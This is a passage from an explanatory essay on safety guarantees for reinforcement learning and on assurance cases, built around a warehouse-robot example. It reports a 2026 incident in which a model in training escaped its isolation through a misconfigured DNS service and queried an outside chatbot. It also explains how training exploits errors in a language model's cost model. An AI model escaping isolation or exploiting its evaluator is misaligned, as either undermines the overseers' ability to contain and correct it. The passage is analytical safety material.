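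Seldonian methods, which release a policy only if it passes a statistical test, assume that their recorded data are genuine. Pinar Ozisik and Philip Thomas found in 2020 that some of these methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. Part of the reason is the weighting that lets a program reuse an older policy's records. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of ten steps, while the new policy would always choose the recorded ones. That record then counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. If it is a fake success among 1,000 records, it alone adds more than 1 to the estimated success rate, although a true success rate can't exceed 1.

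Errors in what the robot observes can be just as damaging. Zuxin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the best policy within a budget may become unsafe under small, carefully chosen disturbances to its observations. Such a policy usually uses its whole budget, so it has no margin for mistakes. One effective attack picks disturbances that increase the robot's reward, so the robot appears to be working well while it breaks the constraint.

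Moving to a new setting breaks several assumptions at once. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that learned constraints can generalize effectively across environments. *ILCL* (2025) describes a good test of this claim. The researchers move each learned constraint into new, randomly generated environments, train a fresh policy there, and run it 1,000 times from different starting points or towards different goals. If any step breaks the true constraint, the run counts as a violation. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor to run a similar test on floor plans the drivers never saw.

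Qadri and colleagues showed that a learned constraint also includes the robot's own braking and steering limits. To make constraints transfer between robots, they suggest recording several different robots, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. This should remove restrictions that come from one robot's slow brakes. But if the recordings from even one robot miss the forklift corner, the combined constraint will miss it too, so good coverage becomes even more important.

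A policy's starting point can also affect the result after 250 million training steps, although convergence theorems often guarantee the same eventual result from any start. Tomilin and colleagues trained robots without a constraint for half the usual steps, then switched to a safe method for the other half. On a task with a robot arm, every method they tried except FOCOPS ended above the constraint's limit. On a walking task, the same procedure helped, because robots trained under the constraint from the beginning had been too cautious.

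### Cost models for language models

Safety Gym's developers suggested in 2019 that a program could learn a cost function from human judgements, just as it can learn a reward. Researchers at Peking University applied this idea to language models in 2023, in a method called Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It works like this:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which is more helpful. Separately, they say which is more harmful, and whether each answer is harmful at all.
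2. A program fits a reward model to the judgements of helpfulness and a cost model to the judgements of harm. The cost model should give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.
3. A Lagrangian method trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit, such as zero.

Negative costs weaken the constraint because very cautious answers can offset a dangerous one. If nine answers score −1 and the tenth scores +9, the average is zero. The warehouse robot's costs are never negative, so a budget at least limits how often very bad runs can happen. Negative scores remove that limit unless something else restricts how low a score can go.

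Training also tends to exploit the cost model's mistakes. As with a proof checker, even a rare mistake becomes likely over many attempts. If the cost model wrongly passes 1% of harmful answers, with independent errors, and training tries 100 harmful answers, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If that answer also scores well on helpfulness, training will make the model more likely to give it. The cost model's error rate on ordinary answers can therefore be much lower than its error rate on the answers that the trained model gives.

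Safe RLHF repeated the procedure for several rounds, collecting new judgements of the newer model's answers each time. This improves coverage because the cost model learns from answers more like the ones it will have to judge. But training continues after the last round of judgements, and some of the high-scoring answers it finds will be of a kind that nobody has judged.

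## How an assurance case should weigh a formal guarantee

Suppose the warehouse company now has the vendor's theorem, the results of a few thousand test runs and a list of worries from floor workers, and must decide whether to switch the robot on. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision so that somebody else can check them.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) build an assurance case from claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through intermediate claims, to a top claim such as "the robot is safe".

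A claim also needs a context, the conditions under which it applies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case (an assurance case about safety) as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way". A robot may be safe enough for a night shift with nobody on the floor but not for the busy week before Christmas.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. For the claim that the robot stays out of the area behind the packing benches, an undercutting defeater would be that the company made its recordings before it moved the benches, and a rebutting defeater would be that a packer saw the robot there.

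The robot's top claim might be that it is safe enough to carry totes of up to 20 kilograms in the main hall during day shifts, with the floor plan of 1 March. A small case could rest on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The learned cost function marks every dangerous patch | An engineer's survey of the hall, made without looking at the function | No forklifts were working on the day of the survey |
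| If its assumptions hold, the training method keeps the expected cost under that function within budget | The vendor's theorem | The theorem covers a mixture of policies, but the vendor installed the last one |
| The assumptions hold in this hall | Measurements of the robot's motion and of how well the recordings cover the floor | A manager has moved the benches |
| The vendor's program carries out the method | Code review, and tests on small problems with known answers | The program uses a neural network where the theorem assumes an exact solver |
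| A robot within budget is unlikely to hurt anyone | Records of how often people stand in the patches | The budget limits an average, so a few runs could be very bad |

The theorem supports only the second sub-claim. The step from the five sub-claims to the top claim also relies on what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, in this case that the robot can't hurt anyone in any other way, such as through a battery fire.

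### Where a theorem enters during development

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building an assurance case while a team develops a learned policy. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones. The procedure has six stages:

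1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings and sets safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and collide on at most 10% of missions. A theorem can't help to choose these numbers.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns them into requirements for the learned component. The specification that a theorem will be about comes from this stage.
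3. **Data.** The team decides what data the policy needs and writes plans for training and testing. A separate group writes a verification plan that the developers don't see. Evidence for a theorem's assumptions about coverage belongs here.
4. **Learning.** The developers train the policy and test it. A theorem about the training method would enter at this stage.
5. **Verification.** The separate group tries to find situations in which the finished policy fails. A theorem about the policy itself, or about a shield around it, would enter here.
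6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy inside the whole system and logs the sequence of events behind each error. The log can reveal that a theorem's assumptions no longer hold.

The vehicle reached the fifth stage. Its verifiers ran 500 missions with everything placed at random and 250 that began close to the obstacle. They also used a model checker, which calculates exactly how likely a mathematical model is to reach a given state. The model was a simplified description of the vehicle's behaviour, with probabilities estimated from another 5,000 trials.

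| | Required | Random tests | Model checking | Tests near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | at least 60% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.51 | 17.52 | 23.48 |
| Missions ending in a collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The formal method's results matched those of the random tests, and both missed the problem near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage, which seems right, although the evidence on completed missions is weak. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way for the 57.6% figure, which is based on 250 missions, and about four points for the 60.8% figure, so neither figure establishes whether the vehicle met the requirement.

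The example also contains two specification gaps. First, the requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 timesteps, but the verifiers compared that limit with an average, which a vehicle can meet while exceeding 20 on many missions. Second, Imrie and colleagues use the code 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas printed for the model checker swap them, and so require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and reach the goal on at most 10%. This is probably only a misprint, since the results in the table make sense, but a model checker would have verified the printed formulas just as readily.

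Aviation has stricter rules for anyone who wants credit for a proof. DO-333, published in 2011, is a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for software in commercial aircraft. It allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests, and in return a developer must, among other things:

- use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning;
- justify the soundness of the method, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false;
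- list and justify every assumption, including those about the computer that will run the software;
- show that the formal requirements correctly express the original ones;
- show, if the proof is about source code, that the property survives translation into machine code.

Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory, because a proof about a program can't show that the program and the hardware work together.

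The warehouse vendor would struggle to satisfy the last two items, because nobody can read the learned cost function and compare it with the original requirement, and the theorem isn't about the robot's code. Under DO-333, the vendor could still mention the theorem but couldn't use it to replace any tests of the robot.

### One in a million, if the assumptions hold

Suppose a theorem puts the chance that the robot enters a dangerous patch at 1 in a million per run, provided that its assumptions hold. An assessor is 95% sure that they do, and thinks that otherwise the chance would be 1 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the formula for combining these numbers:

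> risk = P(ok) × risk if ok + (1 − P(ok)) × risk if not ok
>
> = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01
>
> = 0.00000095 + 0.0005

The total is about 1 in 2,000. The second term, which comes from doubt about the assumptions, is more than 500 times as large as the first.

| Change | Risk per run |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| The theorem guarantees 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
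| Doubt about the assumptions falls from 5% to 2.5% | 1 in 4,000 |
| The risk when the assumptions fail drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Halving the doubt halves the risk, while making the theorem a thousand times stronger barely reduces it. The two terms become equal only when the doubt falls to about 1 in 10,000, and few assessors could honestly claim so little doubt about a warehouse.

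As the last row of the table shows, the company can make a failed assumption less dangerous without making it less likely. For instance, it could install a floor strip that cuts the robot's power when it enters a known danger zone. This doesn't require better mathematics, but the strip has to work even when the theorem's assumptions are false. Using the learned cost function to decide where to lay the strip would gain very little, because an error in that function could also put the strip in the wrong place.

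The 5% usually combines several doubts. If a theorem has five assumptions and the assessor is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%, whether or not the assumptions are related. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against adding up doubts through a whole assurance case, because the confidence calculated for the top-level claim is then always very low. But they accept adding doubts where every sub-claim has to be true, as with a theorem's assumptions.

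The figure of 1 in 2,000 is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about whether the robot's real rate is 1 in a million or 1 in 100. Supervised runs with the dangerous patches roped off can help show which rate is real. If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is only about 5%. After 300 clean runs, which take one robot three and a half days, the assessor's doubt falls from 5% to about 0.26%, and the risk falls to about 1 in 37,000.

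That is a lot to gain from half a week's work, but only if the false assumption would cause trouble in ordinary runs. If the problem is a forklift that comes on the last Friday of the month, 300 runs in one week will probably miss it, so they should hardly change the doubt.

### Adding tests to a theorem

Assessors often support one claim with two separate lines of evidence, or legs, such as a proof and a test campaign. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, tests leave a 5% doubt about a claim and an automatic analysis of the code leaves 10%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is

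> 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5%. Without independence, the combined doubt could be as high as 5%, because the analysis might remove only doubts that the tests had already removed.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption about independence in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification, each writing a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They then ran each program on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

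Different students made mistakes on the same inputs because those inputs were hard, not because the students had copied from one another. A proof and a test campaign can likewise miss the same failures, because the situations an engineer forgets to model tend to be the ones a tester forgets to try.

Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubt about independence by multiplying the confidence that two independent legs would give by the probability that the legs are independent. If the assessor is only 90% sure of independence, this gives 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.5% confidence. That is too pessimistic, since the tests alone gave 95%. The assessor still has the tests if independence fails, so a fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

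Adding a second leg of evidence to an assurance argument can reduce confidence, as Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 2007. They modelled an argument with one leg based on testing and another on verification. In a reasonably plausible example, the second leg cut the assessor's doubt to a third. In other examples, it left the assessor less confident even though its evidence was entirely favourable.

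An invented example with the robot shows how this can happen. Before seeing any evidence, the assessor gives the robot a 50% chance of being safe and the learned cost function a 90% chance of being complete. Both the tests and the proof use that function to define failure. If the function is complete, only a safe robot passes the tests, but if the function is badly incomplete, any robot passes.

The robot passes, which raises its chance of being safe to 50/55, or 91%. Then the vendor also proves that the robot meets the specification. Such a proof is hard when the function is complete, so suppose an attempt succeeds 30% of the time for a safe robot. When the function leaves out most of the dangers, there is little to prove, so the attempt always succeeds.

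| Function | Robot | Before any evidence | After passing the tests | After the proof too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Safe | 45% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Complete | Unsafe | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Incomplete | Safe | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Incomplete | Unsafe | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last column adds up to 23.5%, and safe robots account for 18.5 points of that. The chance that the robot is safe has therefore fallen from 91% to 79%, because a surprisingly easy proof suggests a weak specification. An engineer who had checked the cost function against the floor would not have this reason to suspect it.

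Littlewood and John Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. Their 2012 paper concerns a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. One is complicated and sometimes fails. The other is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. For the robot, the first could be the learned policy, failing on 1 run in 1,000, and the second a small emergency stop with its own proof. If the assessor is 99% sure that the stop is perfect, the chance that both fail on a given run is at most

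> 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This holds even if an imperfect stop fails on exactly the runs where the policy fails. Whether the stop is perfect doesn't change from run to run, so it can't be correlated with which runs the policy fails on.

The assessor's doubts about the two channels can still be connected. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the policy and the stop both rely on a wrong floor plan, in which case the policy fails on 1 run in 100 and the stop is certainly imperfect. The limit then rises to about 1 in 2,000, no better than the limit from the theorem alone.

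Confidence in perfection also makes tests much more informative. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support this. Regulators still approve aircraft because careful design and analysis give them good reason, before the tests begin, to expect no critical faults.

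The technique for combining the two is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the probability that the system is perfect, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. If the robot isn't perfect, a high failure rate would probably have shown up in *n* clean runs, and a tiny one would do little harm. The worst case lies in between, at about 1/*n*. A robot with that rate gets through *n* runs without a failure 37% of the time. With a 95% chance of perfection, the risk on the next run is therefore at most about

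> 0.05 × 0.37 × (1/*n*) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.37) ≈ 0.019/*n*

After 30,000 clean runs, the figure is 1 in 1.6 million. An assessor who started with only 50% confidence in perfection would get about 1 in 108,000. The 3/*N* rule, which uses no earlier confidence, gives 1 in 10,000.

Many of the theorems about constrained learning can't supply this initial confidence, because they limit only an average cost and don't guarantee perfection. An assessor can use a proof about a shield or a barrier function, because it can support a claim that the robot will never enter a marked patch. Even a modest proof about a small filter is therefore more useful here than an impressive one about the training method.

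### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and found that all of them could give implausible answers. One case depended on a complete list of hazards. When they cut the confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another method averaged the confidence in sub-claims. With one sub-claim at 95% and one at 50%, the result was 72.5%, but dividing the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raised the result to 90.9%.

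Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should not calculate anything until the argument is logically sound. Nobody could judge a sub-claim true at 0.01% confidence, so the assessment would stop there. They consider the second example contrived because each of the ten parts would rest on less evidence and deserve less confidence. Both replies are reasonable defences of the arithmetic, but neither justifies the confidence values used in it.

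The one-line calculation for the robot is simple enough to avoid the problems in Graydon and Holloway's examples, but its result depends heavily on the 95% confidence in the assumptions. An assessor who is 80% sure of them gets a risk of 1 in 500, and one who is 99% sure gets nearly 1 in 10,000. No experiment establishes which assessor is right. The advice is the same across that whole range, because reducing doubt about the assumptions lowers the risk a lot, while strengthening the theorem has almost no effect.

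Leaving numbers out also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on precise risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts that they hadn't expressed as numbers.

Practitioners mostly do without such calculations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that the obstacles they named include poor guidance, weak safety culture and the difficulty of knowing how far to trust a confidence figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument about AI and cyberattacks. Numerical confidence was hard to establish, but the attempt improved the case.

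Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence. Their method, Assurance 2.0, is mainly qualitative and requires a case to be indefeasible, meaning that assessors have looked for every credible doubt and either answered it or judged it too small to change the decision. One way to find doubts is to write a counter-case, the strongest possible argument that the robot is unsafe. The forklift drivers would be good people to ask for help.

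Assurance 2.0 also asks whether a piece of evidence can tell a claim from its opposite. One measure of this compares how likely the evidence would be in each case:

> (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

Suppose the claim is that the learned cost function marks every dangerous patch. The vendor's theorem about the training method would be just as provable if the function left out the forklift corner. Its probability is therefore the same whether the claim is true or false, and the measure is zero. If the engineer's survey would find nothing missing 90% of the time when the function is complete and 20% of the time when it isn't, the measure is (0.9 − 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.64. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" and "high" instead of figures, and those are enough to show that the survey is useful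 evidence for this claim and the theorem isn't.

A learned policy may be unable to meet a standard as high as indefeasibility. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody has that for a deep neural network. The company might still build an indefeasible case for a small shield around the policy, assuming the policy could do anything.

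### Safety cases at AI developers

AI developers have begun to use this kind of argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

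OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards during research, use by its own staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and OpenAI will halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The company relies on four kinds of protection, none of which is a formal guarantee: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training alone can yet prevent harm.

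An incident in September 2026 showed why one layer of protection isn't enough. A model in training escaped its isolation through a badly configured DNS service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since added blocks in two separate layers, and a central control can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

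OpenAI's faster stop, like the warehouse's power-cutting strip, reduces the harm when an assumption about isolation turns out to be false. The two new blocks should also help, though Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to test them together as well as separately. OpenAI has also invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organizations to evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

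### Failures in software and in learning

An assessor looking for defeaters can start from past failures. Each of the six places where a guarantee can fail has an example in verified software and a similar one in safe reinforcement learning.

| Place | Verified software | Safe reinforcement learning | Evidence that would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once | In Yue and colleagues' tests, the inferred constraints left out forbidden squares that didn't affect the expert's route | A survey that doesn't use the recordings; a deliberately unsafe policy, to see whether it passes |
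| Model of the environment | Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its messages could arrive twice | Shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact missed their safety level | Measurements on site, and an alarm for events that the model rules out |
| Proof | libcrux's build accepted a false lemma without checking it | Goodall and Belardinelli's printed theorem seems to leave out part of the backup policy's risk | A machine-checked proof, with a log showing that the checker skipped nothing |
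| Checker | Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture | Three neural-network verifiers "proved" false properties | A second run on current checkers that share no code |
| Code | CompCert printed some correct instructions with their arguments in the wrong order | Kim and colleagues' program replaced the method in their theorem with a neural network | Proofs about the program itself, or tests on problems with known answers |
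| Deployment | Defences against timing leaks in seL4 worked less well on newer processors | Small disturbances to its observations can make a policy break its budget | Monitoring of the assumptions, and a new review after every change to the building or the robot |

The two middle columns differ in what was proved and how the proof was checked. CompCert's proof is about the compiler that people use, and a proof checker has accepted every step. Most of the learning theorems are proved only on paper, for an idealized algorithm. In those cases, the policy that drives the robot and the program that trained it are both entirely outside the verification boundary, so the good record of proved code is not evidence about such a policy.

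The comparison is fairer for a verified shield or barrier function, because the proof concerns something that runs on the robot. Even then, the unproved parts are much harder to inspect. A careful team could read the connecting code of a verified distributed system in a day or two, but the unproved parts of the robot may include a camera system and the learned cost function.
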